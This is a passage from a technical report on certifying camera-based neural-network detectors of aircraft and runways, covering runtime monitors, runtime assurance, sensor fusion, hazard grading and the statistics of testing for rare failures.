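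Reconstruction error is also poorly suited to small objects. An unfamiliar drone measuring 14 by 4 pixels covers 56 of the tile's 262,144 pixels. Even if the autoencoder removed it completely, the average squared error would rise by at most about 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a monitor can detect an unfamiliar scene but will usually miss an unfamiliar aircraft in a familiar scene.

Another type of monitor measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. One version, deep support vector data description, trains a network to place familiar images close to a central point, then scores each new image by its distance from that point. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* lists this method and several autoencoders among the monitors that Koutsoukos's group evaluated. The test data included airport images.

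Koutsoukos combines these scores with conformal prediction, the method used earlier to widen runway boxes. Suppose developers hold back 999 familiar images, and only nine of them score at least as high as the new one. Counting the new image, ten in a thousand score that high, so the monitor can reject it at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. This method controls the false-alarm rate on familiar images but doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar ones the monitor catches. At one image a second, a 1 per cent rate still produces 36 false alarms an hour.

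A monitor that uses the detector's features may share its mistakes. If Daedalean's network represented a traffic cone similarly to a helicopter mast, the cone's features would be close to those of the training images and the monitor would accept it.

### Daedalean's measurements

Daedalean's own learned monitor uses an ensemble of four runway networks, trained from different random starting weights. Each network predicts the six runway quantities and an uncertainty for each. For one quantity, if network *m* predicts μₘ with standard deviation σₘ, and μ̄ is the average prediction, the combined variance is

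$$
\sigma^2=\frac14\sum_{m=1}^{4}\sigma_m^2+\frac14\sum_{m=1}^{4}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2
$$

For example, four networks might each predict an angle with an uncertainty of 0.5 degrees. If their predictions are 40.2, 39.8, 40.1 and 39.9 degrees, the combined standard deviation is 0.52 degrees. If they are 36, 44, 38 and 42 degrees, it is 3.2 degrees. The monitor combines the variances and covariances of all six quantities into one score and rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

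Daedalean tested the monitor on runway crops from its validation data and on false detections without a runway, collected in flight. It expressed the threshold as a multiple of the score that 99 per cent of training images fell below. The report doesn't specify which outcome its recall and precision refer to, but recall rises with the threshold, so they appear to describe accepted runway crops. The table follows that reading.

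| Threshold | Runway crops accepted | Accepted crops that contained a runway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| 0.66 (chosen) | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| 1.06 | 99.1% | 87.6% |

These figures also put an upper limit on the share of false detections that the monitor accepted. For every 1,000 runway crops in the test, it accepted about 14 false crops at the chosen threshold and about 140 at the loosest, so there must have been at least that many false crops per 1,000 runway crops. At the chosen threshold, the monitor therefore rejected at least 90 per cent of the false crops, and it wrongly rejected 3.6 per cent of the runway crops.

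This result is good, but the test was easy because every unfamiliar image was a crop without a runway. The test didn't measure whether the monitor would flag a real runway as unfamiliar when seen at night or at an airport not in the training data. Daedalean also chose the threshold on the same images, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. It warns that developers must show that the networks in an ensemble have no common failure modes.

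In the wrongly rejected images that Daedalean shows, the runway is very distant, very close or hard to see. Those errors are likely to recur in successive frames, so a strict threshold delays the start of guidance. The score also rises when an image is merely difficult, because it includes each network's own predicted uncertainty. Daedalean suggests using only the disagreement between the networks instead.

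### Switching to a trusted system

Runtime assurance goes further than withholding an output. A monitor watches a complex function that engineers can't fully verify, and if safety is at risk, a switch gives control to a simpler recovery function that they can fully verify. The standard ASTM F3269-17 describes this arrangement for drones. It requires strong development evidence for the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, which might allow less evidence for the complex function. In an example in its appendix, the complex function is a human pilot, and the recovery system takes over to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

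The arrangement adds risks of its own. Let λ be the number of dangerous failures of the complex function per hour, *d* the share that the monitor catches in time, φ the number of false alarms per hour, and *r* the chance that a switch to the fallback goes wrong. The rate of unsafe outcomes is then roughly

$$
\lambda(1-d)+(\lambda d+\varphi)\,r
$$

If a network fails once per 100 hours, its monitor catches 99 per cent of those failures and raises one false alarm every ten hours, and one in a thousand switches to the fallback goes wrong, then missed failures and bad switches together occur at a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Missed failures account for almost half of this, and unnecessary switches for nearly all the rest. A more sensitive monitor could therefore make the aircraft less safe by raising more false alarms.

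The monitor also has to act early enough for the fallback to work. Detecting a failed traffic display two seconds before a collision, for example, is too late to prevent the accident.

### The taxiing aircraft

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration in which a neural network estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images and a controller uses the estimate to steer. Cofer works at the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace. According to the project's website, Assured Autonomy, Collins worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Cofer acknowledges a DARPA contract for the work in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020).

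The safety requirement was to keep the aircraft on the pavement. The system also had to avoid unnecessary stops, since a monitor that halted the aircraft whenever there was any doubt would be safe but useless. The team therefore used several monitors, each with a different source of information.

| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up GPS velocity over time to estimate the distance from the centreline | Preferred source |
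| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate; also corrects the GPS estimate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration | When the GPS and vision monitors are both unavailable |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | To allow recovery after the system has slowed or stopped the aircraft |

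The systems are used in this order because of how quickly small errors grow. A constant velocity error of 0.1 metres per second moves the GPS estimate 6 metres off in a minute. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared moves the inertial estimate 18 metres off in the same time, because the position error grows with the square of the time. The vision monitor doesn't drift, so the system can use it to reset the GPS estimate.

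Software selects the monitor with the most reliable current estimate and issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. It uses the aircraft's current distance from the centreline and the point where the aircraft would stop if it braked. The team generated this software from formal specifications, with a proof that it meets them.

The command to slow down avoids many full stops. An aircraft moving at 10 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is heading 5 degrees away from the centreline, it drifts 2.2 metres sideways in that distance. At half the speed, it needs about 6 metres and drifts half a metre. The extra time may also improve the network's estimate and reduce the monitors' uncertainty.

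The researchers tested the system with networks they had deliberately trained badly. In one test, a network trained only on morning images steered the aircraft at four in the afternoon, first without the monitors and then with them. When the monitors were on, the system intervened to keep the aircraft safe. In another test, a network trained only on afternoon images operated at noon, and the system slowed or halted the aircraft because of its predicted distance from the centreline.

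These runs show that the architecture can contain a bad network's errors, but not how reliably, because Cofer's presentation reports individual runs and gives no rates of missed interventions or unnecessary stops.

Accounts of the confidence monitor differ slightly. Cima and colleagues include it among the monitors that can stop the aircraft, but they also quote the 2020 paper's description of it as untrusted and not used to enforce safety. In the presentation, its only role is to allow recovery. Either way, the protection comes mainly from GPS, inertial sensors and conventional vision, not from a learned detector of unfamiliar images.

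### Why the method may not work in flight

Cima and colleagues accept that runtime assurance can work for taxiing but reject it as a general substitute for assuring the network itself. EASA does not recognise ASTM F3269-17 as an acceptable means of compliance.

Part of their objection concerns the recovery function. A taxiing aircraft can brake, although stopping on an active runway may endanger others. An aircraft in flight has to manoeuvre instead, and which manoeuvre is safe depends on where the terrain and the other traffic are. If the camera was the only sensor that could detect that traffic, the recovery function lacks the information it needs to choose a safe manoeuvre.

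The monitor has a similar problem. The taxiing monitors could compare the network's estimate with GPS, but no such reference exists for a glider that broadcasts nothing. To detect that the network had missed the glider, the monitor would have to find the glider itself, which would make it another traffic detector. Cima and colleagues argue that developers would probably do better to put that complexity into the original detector.

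Safety is distinct from availability. Even if a monitor caught every failure of the traffic detector, a detector that failed every ten minutes would leave the pilot without a useful traffic display. Switching between two controllers can also cause interactions that are hard to analyse, so the combined system may be less safe than its parts suggest.

The report instead proposes limiting the network to single images and leaving as much as possible to conventional software. It treats the out-of-distribution detector as an essential runtime monitor, but gives the network, tracker and monitor together a high assurance level, which adding an F3269 system can't reduce. Daedalean, which co-wrote the report, has a commercial interest in learning assurance, though the report leaves open whether future work could find a way to give credit for runtime assurance.

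The objection is strongest for autonomous aircraft. An advisory system can simply fall back on warning the pilot that traffic detection is unavailable. A monitor that detects glare or darkness can trigger that warning without finding any traffic itself, but it can't warn of a glider that the network misses in a clear, ordinary image.

### The case for runtime assurance

Conventional software assurance requires software to do what its requirements state and nothing else (Cofer, 2023). Tests that exercise every line of code can't establish this for a neural network, because they reveal little about what it has learned. Cofer gives an example from a formal analysis of a collision avoidance network. The network turned away correctly from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but failed to turn away from an incoming one at the minimum distance. Runtime assurance is meant to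 keep the aircraft safe even if such unexpected behavior remains.

The monitors can check whether the aircraft is leaving the runway, a permitted area or its safe range of speeds, which is often much simpler than interpreting an image as the network does. Cofer acknowledges the difficulty that Cima and colleagues raise, and asks whether engineers can always define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

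The project's next phase applied the architecture to collision avoidance in flight. Its design includes a baseline avoidance function that can take over from the learned one, so the aircraft can recover without braking. This answers the objection that a flying aircraft has no fallback. But the design receives traffic positions by ADS-B, so it doesn't address the problem of detecting traffic that broadcasts nothing.

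Deciding when to switch to a fallback system can also be complex. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus (2020) trained a controller by trial and error to make that decision, and it consistently outperformed a switch designed by engineers. However, the component meant to guard against failures of an unverified function then includes learned behaviour that itself needs assurance.

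### Safety nets

A safety net offers a stronger guarantee for a narrower problem. Developers start with a complete table of correct answers and train a network to reproduce it in much less memory. They then run the network on every entry and store the entries it gets wrong in a small correction table. In flight, the software checks the correction table first and uses the network only if the input isn't there. A poor network makes the correction table larger but doesn't make the combined answers less accurate.

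*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on two simplified collision avoidance systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons and reproduced at least 97 per cent of the table entries. With the corrections added, the answers matched the full table everywhere. Together, the network and corrections were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for turns and more than ten times smaller than the one for climbs and descents.

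Christensen and colleagues check more points than an earlier version of the method did, but their guarantee applies only to the points in the table. The earlier version divided the inputs into continuous regions and used formal verification to check each one, which also covers values between the points. Christensen and colleagues also fixed both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second in the turning system, and the tables for the full operational systems would be up to 10,000 times larger.

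These networks take measurements from other equipment as input, such as distance, bearing, heading and time to closest approach, rather than images. A safety net for a camera system would need the correct answer for every possible image, and there are far too many to list. The method can therefore protect the choice of manoeuvre once the system has detected another aircraft, but not the detection itself when that relies on a camera.

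### Combining the camera with other sensors

Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sources into one estimate. If a camera gives a distance *x₁* with standard deviation σ₁ and a radar gives *x₂* with σ₂, and their errors are independent and zero on average, the best weighted average is

$$
x=\frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2+x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2}
$$

For a camera estimate of 2,600 metres with σ₁ = 400 and a radar estimate of 3,000 metres with σ₂ = 50, the fused estimate is 2,994 metres. The camera contributes almost nothing to the distance but may supply a much more precise direction. If poor calibration reduced σ₁ to 40 metres, the fused estimate would fall to 2,756 metres, so fusion with an overconfident network can be less accurate than using the radar alone.

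Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to test whether the network's errors average zero. If the average isn't zero, developers should correct the training data or identify the conditions that cause the bias and handle those separately. An average over all conditions isn't enough, because a network whose errors average zero overall can still be consistently wrong over snow, for example.

Combining different sensors can also reduce the number of missed aircraft. If a camera misses 5 per cent of aircraft, a radar misses 10 per cent and the misses are independent, only 0.5 per cent of aircraft go undetected by both. If an alert from either sensor triggers a warning, however, the pilot receives the false alarms from both. Requiring both sensors to agree removes most false alarms but raises the share of missed aircraft to 14.5 per cent.

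A transponder receiver adds much less protection than these figures suggest, because it misses the aircraft the camera is meant to find. A second vision algorithm could find them, and if it were conventional software, it wouldn't have learned the same false link between cones and helicopters. But glare, darkness or a dirty lens will affect both algorithms if they use the same camera.

Such a common cause can outweigh everything gained from redundancy. If both sensors fail together in a fraction *c* of encounters and otherwise miss aircraft independently with probabilities *p₁* and *p₂*, the chance that both miss is

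$$
P=c+(1-c)\,p_1p_2
$$

If the two sensors miss 5 and 10 per cent of aircraft outside the shared failures, and *c* is 2 per cent, then about 2.5 per cent of aircraft go undetected by both. That is five times the rate if their misses were independent. Making either sensor perfect outside the shared failures would reduce the rate only to 2 per cent.

An FAA report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), shows how a monitor can contribute to a common failure. It describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. The system has cameras on the nose and both wings, each connected to its own neural network. A filter in front of each network blocks unfamiliar images, leaving that network without an output. A flight management system combines the three results.

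The three channels protect against a broken camera or a failed computer, but poor light affects all three at once. The example network, trained on simulated images from four lighting conditions, had an average squared error of 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the other conditions. A network trained only on afternoon images had an error of 68.9 at night. If the filters correctly rejected images because the training data didn't cover such dark conditions, all three channels could stop producing output at the same time, a loss that Paul and colleagues class as catastrophic.

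Removing the filters would make the system give wrong guidance instead of none, and both are classed as catastrophic. A fourth camera would also need light, whereas satellite navigation would work in the dark unless someone was jamming it.

Developers can't measure *c* by testing each sensor separately. They have to run the sensors in the same encounters, including some in bad weather and low light, and count how often the sensors fail together. To show with 95 per cent confidence that joint misses occur in fewer than one encounter in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 independent encounters with no joint misses.

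## From missed detections to accident risk

A missed detection leads to a collision only if the undetected aircraft is on a collision course and nothing else prevents the accident. To judge how serious a miss is, engineers first make a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways a function can fail and grades the effect of each on the aircraft and its occupants. Cima and colleagues made one for both proposed uses of their traffic detector, as an aid to the pilot and as an input to a fully autonomous flight computer.

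### The hazard assessment for traffic detection

The table combines their entries. A threat is another aircraft on a collision course. An announced failure is one reported to the crew or, in an autonomous aircraft, to a higher-level system.

| Failure | Pilot advice | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Announced loss of detection, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Announced loss of detection, threat present | Minor | Hazardous |
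| Unannounced loss, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Unannounced loss, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong traffic information, announced | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong traffic information, unannounced, no threat | Major | Catastrophic |
| Wrong traffic information, unannounced, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Traffic data missing from the display or shown incorrectly | Major | Not listed |
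| Alerts continue below 300 feet | Major | Not listed |
| Video picture of the traffic missing or misleading | Minor | Not listed |

With a pilot on board, a loss of detection that the system announces is minor because the crew know they have to look for traffic themselves. An autonomous aircraft may have no other way of finding traffic in time. If it loses detection without warning, the failure is hazardous even when no other aircraft is nearby, because it would become catastrophic if one arrived on a collision course.

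Misleading detections are catastrophic in autonomous flight even when no other aircraft is near, because a false detection could make the flight computer pitch the aircraft down when it is close to the ground. The software suppresses its output below 300 feet, but an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute from 400 feet hits the ground in 16 seconds. Developers of an autonomous system therefore can't simply lower the reporting threshold until misses become rare.

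When a working detector misses one glider, the failure fits best under unannounced wrong information with a threat present, rather than total loss of function, because the display wrongly shows a clear sky. That failure is graded hazardous when the system advises a pilot and catastrophic when it acts autonomously. Some of the grades are harder to reconcile. Traffic data that never reaches the display is graded only major and an unannounced loss of function is graded hazardous, although either could leave the pilot just as unaware of a threat.

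The grades rest on six assumptions:

- Once warned that the detector has failed, the crew are ready to look for traffic.
- The manufacturer provides that warning and a procedure for responding to it.
- The crew stay as alert to traffic as they would be without the system.
- They can decide how to avoid traffic without the video picture.
- An autonomous aircraft takes appropriate action when the detector reports a failure.
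- Neither air traffic control nor the other aircraft's avoidance system prevents the collision.

The last assumption is cautious, because in practice one of them sometimes would. The assumption about alertness matters most and is the least cautious. A missed threat is classed as hazardous rather than catastrophic only because the pilot may still see it. If pilots look out less once they have a traffic display, the advisory case becomes more like the autonomous one. Moving from hazardous to catastrophic on the FAA's scale for large aeroplanes would tighten the limit from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

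### From frames to encounters

Those limits apply to flight hours, while developers usually measure misses per frame. Consider a detector that has five frames in which to find an approaching aircraft and misses it in 20 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all five is

$$
0.2^5=0.00032
$$

or about 0.03 per cent. But suppose that in 1 per cent of encounters, perhaps those with a white glider against bright cloud, the miss rate is 95 per cent. The overall chance becomes

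$$
0.99\times0.2^5+0.01\times0.95^5=0.0081
$$

or about 0.8 per cent, 25 times as high. Recall per frame hardly changes, falling from 80 to 79.25 per cent. Extra frames don't help much either. With ten frames, independent misses would all coincide in one encounter in ten million, but the mixed detector would still miss 0.6 per cent of aircraft.

Cima and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. One is an isolated glitch that changing a single pixel might remove, so an error in the next frame is no more likely than usual. The other occurs where the training data were sparse or the task is harder, and it tends to persist from frame to frame. Persistent errors are more likely on a collision course, because a glider that hardly moves in the picture may stay in front of the same cloud until it is very close.

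If we assume that an aircraft meets one unannounced threat every 10,000 hours, we can convert these figures into hourly rates. If misses were independent, the rate of undetected threats would be 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, within the hazardous limit of 10⁻⁷. With the mixed detector, it would be 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, about eight times that limit. Both rates would be far above the catastrophic limit.

The rate of threats is uncertain. Katz and colleagues estimate that mid-air collisions in American general aviation occur about once every 4 million flight hours, 160 times the worldwide rate for jet airliners. They also estimate that fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, ends in a collision. Near misses must therefore occur at least once every 400,000 hours, not counting threats that pilots noticed and avoided earlier.

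### Finding the conditions that cause repeated misses

Developers can start by checking how often one miss follows another. The table below gives the chance of missing the next frame in the example above.

| Consecutive misses so far | Same 20% miss rate in every encounter | 1% of encounters with a 95% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 21% |
| 1 | 20% | 23% |
| 2 | 20% | 34% |
| 3 | 20% | 59% |
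| 4 | 20% | 83% |

The test data need to contain complete encounters rather than selected frames, because the problem shows up in longer runs of misses and would barely be visible if only neighbouring frames were compared.

The next step is to find out what those encounters have in common. Cima and colleagues recommend studying average errors within separate parts of the range of operating conditions, as well as across the whole range. For a traffic detector, that could mean grouping encounters by background, sun angle, aircraft type and position in the image. People should also look at the longest runs of misses, because the cause may be something nobody thought to record.

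Rare conditions need a large test. If a condition occurs in 1 per cent of encounters, a set of 100 encounters has a 37 per cent chance of containing no examples of it. Collecting about 30 examples would take some 3,000 encounters, unless the developers seek the condition out. If developers also divide the data into 200 groups and test each at the 5 per cent significance level, about ten will look unusually bad by chance, so they need new recordings to confirm a suspected weakness.

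Public data have rarely been adequate for estimating accident risk from missed detections. *A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course* (2021) identifies only two earlier public datasets, one with 24 simulated encounters and one with four real ones. The two fixed-wing aircraft in the real dataset were not on collision courses. Amazon's dataset is far larger, but few of its recordings show poor visibility.

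### What a generalisation bound guarantees

A network's error on test images is only an estimate of its error on new ones. A generalisation bound limits the gap between them. Cima and colleagues express it as the error measured during development plus a term that shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows. For a finished network tested on *n* independent images, one standard version is

$$
E_{\text{new}}\le E_{\text{test}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}
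$$

Here *E* is the share of images the network gets wrong, and the statement holds with probability 1 − δ over the choice of test images. With 55,000 independent images and 95 per cent confidence, the extra term is about 0.5 percentage points, so a measured error of 5 per cent guarantees an expected error of no more than about 5.5 per cent. A million images would reduce the term to 0.12 points. Making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many images.

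The developers must not have used the test images to choose the network. If they test 100 versions on those images and keep the best, they must replace ln(1/δ) with ln(100/δ), which makes the extra term about 60 per cent larger.

Another type of bound covers every network that training could have produced, so developers can apply it to the training images themselves. It depends on the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of examples that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give the theorem for errors with a fixed maximum. Apart from a constant, the extra term is

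$$
\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}
$$

For a network with 100 million weights, *d* is typically at least 100 million. With a million images, the extra term would be about 10. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound provides no information. *Confidence Dimension for Deep Learning based on Hoeffding Inequality and Relative Evaluation* (2022) also calls such bounds loose for networks with more parameters than training examples. Jiang (2019), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Neural Networks*, adds that this theory predicts very large networks will perform poorly on new data, which is not what researchers observe. A separate test set therefore gives a more useful guarantee.

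Both bounds assume that the images are independent and come from the same distribution as those in flight. As with conformal prediction, successive frames or a new region can violate these assumptions. Even when the assumptions hold, the bounds cover only the average error, so the mixed detector could satisfy a bound of 21 per cent on misses per frame and still fail to report most gliders against cloud.

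### How many hours a test would take

Testing the whole system in flight avoids converting from frames to hours, but it takes an enormous amount of time. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is *e*^(−λ*n*). Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

$$
\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}
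$$

Showing that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours therefore takes about 3 billion hours without one. Katz and colleagues estimate that the world's jet airliners fly more than 75 million hours a year, so the whole fleet would need about 40 years. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the network would restart the count, because the new weights could fail in different situations.

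Most flight hours contain no threat, so testing encounters is more efficient. The next table again assumes one threat per 10,000 hours.

| Limit per flight hour | Hours without failure | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 30 |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 300,000 |

For comparison, Katz and colleagues report that the developers of ACAS Xa, the designated successor to TCAS, flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. If a detector missed no aircraft in 279 encounters, that would show only that its miss rate was below about 1.1 per cent. The ACAS team used the flights mainly to find problems and check its simulations. Scripted encounters also have to match the mix of light, backgrounds and aircraft in ordinary flying. If all 3,000 took place in clear weather, they would provide no evidence of the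 miss rate in haze.

### Simulated encounters

Developers of collision avoidance systems already rely heavily on simulation. Katz and colleagues describe encounter models, which generate realistic pairs of flight paths. Researchers built one generation of these models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of such a model samples the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and another determines how they change from moment to moment. Separate models cover gliders, ultralights and balloons.

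Researchers simulate the same encounters with and without the avoidance system. The risk ratio is the share of encounters that lead to a near mid-air collision with the system, divided by the share without it. By this method, TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots follow its advice.

Measuring rare failures still takes a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues note that estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ requires billions of simulated encounters. Simulating a camera system also requires an image for every frame. A computer that generated and analysed 100 frames a second would take about eight years to process a billion 25-second encounters at one frame per second of flight.

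*Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) describes a method that needs less computation because it replaces the network with a formula for its chance of detecting an aircraft. The chance falls linearly with range within a set band of distances and is zero outside it. The researchers compared how many near mid-air collisions occurred under this deliberately pessimistic model and under the real networks. But the formula depends only on range, so it assigns a glider the same chance of detection against cloud as against clear sky.

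### A study that reduced simulated collision risk

In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), Corso, Katz and colleagues used simulation to change how a network learns. Errors of the same size can have very different consequences. For example, if another aircraft is 50 feet above and the network places it 150 feet above, the controller still has reason to descend, but if the network places it 50 feet below, the controller may climb into it.

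The researchers first estimated how each error would affect the rest of the encounter. They then added that risk, ρ, to the usual training loss:

$$
L_R=L+\lambda\,\rho(s,\hat{s}-s)
$$

Here *s* is the true situation, *ŝ* is the network's estimate and λ now sets the weight of the risk term. They also generated more training data for situations where an error makes the most difference. A collision that no manoeuvre can prevent gets little weight, because better detection wouldn't change the outcome. In a preliminary test with a simulated pendulum, the new loss raised the average time before failure from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500.

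In simulated encounters, the method cut collision risk by up to 37 per cent compared with a network trained in the usual way. This is a useful gain, but a relative reduction doesn't show that either network would meet a safety target. If the original risk were 10⁻⁶ per hour, a 37 per cent cut would only lower it to 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The result also depends on how the researchers represented errors. In their risk calculation, the chance of an error depends only on the current situation. For the aircraft, this includes whether other traffic is present, its relative height and vertical speed, the time until horizontal separation is lost and the previous command. It doesn't include the background or the light, so the calculation treats repeated misses of a glider against cloud as separate chance events. Corso and colleagues partly allow for errors in their model by giving extra weight to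 the worst outcomes, but that doesn't identify the conditions that cause repeated misses.

The benefit also depends on the mix of encounters. Suppose the method removed 37 per cent of missed encounters in the easy conditions of the earlier example and none in the difficult 1 per cent. The total number of missed encounters would fall by only about 1.5 per cent, because nearly all of them occur in difficult conditions.

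### Sampling rare failures

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations by choosing dangerous cases more often than they occur in service, then correcting for the choice. If *p(x)* is how often case *x* occurs in service, *q(x)* how often the researchers sample it, and *f(x)* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure probability from *N* samples is

$$
\hat{P}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}
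$$

For example, if one landing in 1,000 is in low sun, an ordinary sample of 1,000 landings will contain about one. Researchers could instead make half the sample low-sun landings, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 100 of those 500 landings fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.02 per cent.

The correction is accurate only if the assumed frequencies are. If low sun actually occurs in one landing in 100, the true figure is ten times higher. The estimate will also be too low if the sampling leaves out a type of failure.

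Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, applied the method to a neural network that detects runways. They varied the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway, generated an image for each combination and recorded whether the network missed the runway. They then fitted a statistical model to these results to predict the chance of failure at untested points. The program selected further test points where the prediction was uncertain, near the predicted boundary between success and failure, or inside likely failure regions.

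Importance sampling on this statistical model takes little computation because it needs no new images. In tests by Moss and colleagues, the method was more accurate than the alternatives and needed orders of magnitude fewer runs of the real system. They wrote that their method was being used to supplement the FAA certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. Two of them worked at Xwing, a San Francisco company.

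With only two variables, the search can cover the approach path thoroughly. It can't find failures caused by rain, dirt or an unfamiliar airport if the simulated images don't vary in those ways. It may also miss a small failure region between tested points. The resulting probability is per approach, so engineers have to combine it with the number of approaches per flight hour and the consequences of a missed detection.

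Stress testing has the narrower aim of finding failures. Engineers can create difficult encounters by choosing the vertical speeds and miss distances themselves. Katz and colleagues also describe adaptive stress testing, in which a program learns by trial and error to find the most likely sequence of events leading to a failure. Both approaches help developers correct weaknesses, but neither shows how often the failures would occur in service.

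### Statistical certification

Levy and Perl propose that an authority set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs, with a statistical test to check whether the network complies. Their framework uses RoMA, described earlier, which estimates how often random changes to one image cause an error. An extension, gRoMA, draws a random set of images from one category, applies RoMA to each image the network classifies correctly and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error, using the same type of formula as the first generalisation bound.

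That margin is far too wide for an aviation target. With 1,000 images, it is about 4 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. Reducing it to 10⁻⁹ would take about 1.5 billion billion images.

RoMA's estimates for single images can be much smaller because they rely on a fitted normal distribution. In a normal distribution, an outcome with a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the average. A few thousand samples can show whether the middle of the distribution looks normal, but almost none of them fall that far out. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption of normality doesn't hold for every type of input.

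A more basic problem for hazard detection is that gRoMA tests only images that the network already classifies correctly. A network that missed half of all gliders could still get an excellent result on the other half. Because the method measures only how stable the correct answers are, developers need a separate measure of how many answers are correct.

### Credit for other barriers

A detector doesn't have to meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ alone if other safeguards can stop the accident. Suppose threats occur at 10⁻⁴ per hour, the camera misses one in 1,000, and the pilot fails to see one in 100 of the aircraft that the camera misses. The collision rate is then

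$$
10^{-4}\times10^{-3}\times10^{-2}=10^{-9}\text{ per hour}
$$

A few thousand encounters could test the camera's part of this claim, and a few hundred could test the pilot's. But the pilot's miss rate has to be measured on encounters that the camera missed. If haze hides the same aircraft from both, and the pilot overlooks half of those the camera missed instead of one in 100, the collision rate is 50 times higher.

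A landing aid can use a database as another safeguard. In *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén assess a hypothetical system that helps a pilot find runway lights and markings in fog. Losing sight of them is a minor failure before the pilot decides to continue the descent, but a hazardous one in the last 100 feet. Matching a detected light to the wrong place on the runway could be catastrophic. The maximum acceptable probability ranges from 10⁻³ per flight hour for minor failures to 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones.

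Using invented failure rates, Forsberg and colleagues found that a single set of equipment met the limits for minor and major failures but not the hazardous limit of 10⁻⁷. They consider meeting that limit unrealistic without redundant equipment. To prevent wrong matches, the system compares each detected light with its known position in a database. They call a dangerous mismatch extremely unlikely, because both the detection and the database would have to be wrong, but they don't calculate its probability. The system also uses the aircraft's position to locate each light, so an error in that position could make the lights of a parallel runway match the database entry for the intended one, even if the detection and the database were both correct.

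Developers can also count the pilot's lookout twice. In the hazard assessment by Cima and colleagues, a missed threat is graded hazardous with a pilot and catastrophic without one, so the grade already accounts for the lookout. The 10⁻⁷ limit therefore applies to threats that the camera misses. A developer who multiplied the camera's miss rate by the pilot's before comparing it with that limit would be counting the lookout again.

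## How pilots use and check the output

The argument for an advisory detector depends on the pilot seeing the alert, believing it when it is right and acting in time. In the design by Cima and colleagues, the camera's tracks go to the aircraft's existing detect-and-avoid system, which merges them with TCAS traffic and shows both on a cockpit display.

### What appears on the display

Traffic detected by the camera has its own symbols, so the pilot can tell it apart from TCAS traffic. Both sets of symbols have normal, caution and warning versions. Colours could also show whether a position is measured or extrapolated. If the system merges the camera and TCAS data incorrectly, one aircraft may appear as two symbols.

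Hughes writes that PilotEye will work with any standards-based traffic display and that pilots will be able to zoom in on traffic with an iPad. Its developers told Vertical, a helicopter magazine, that they saw the camera's output as one more layer on a display that already shows radar, lightning and terrain alerts.

The zoomed picture is a crop of the camera image around the detected object. Cima and colleagues call it clear proof of a correct detection, and it would also let the pilot see if the system had labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. But enlarging a crop adds no detail. At 3 kilometres, the 10-metre aircraft in the earlier example covers 14 by 4 pixels, which would look like a few rows of coloured blocks. At 500 metres its wings span about 80 pixels and the picture is clearer, but at that closing speed only four seconds remain before the aircraft meet.

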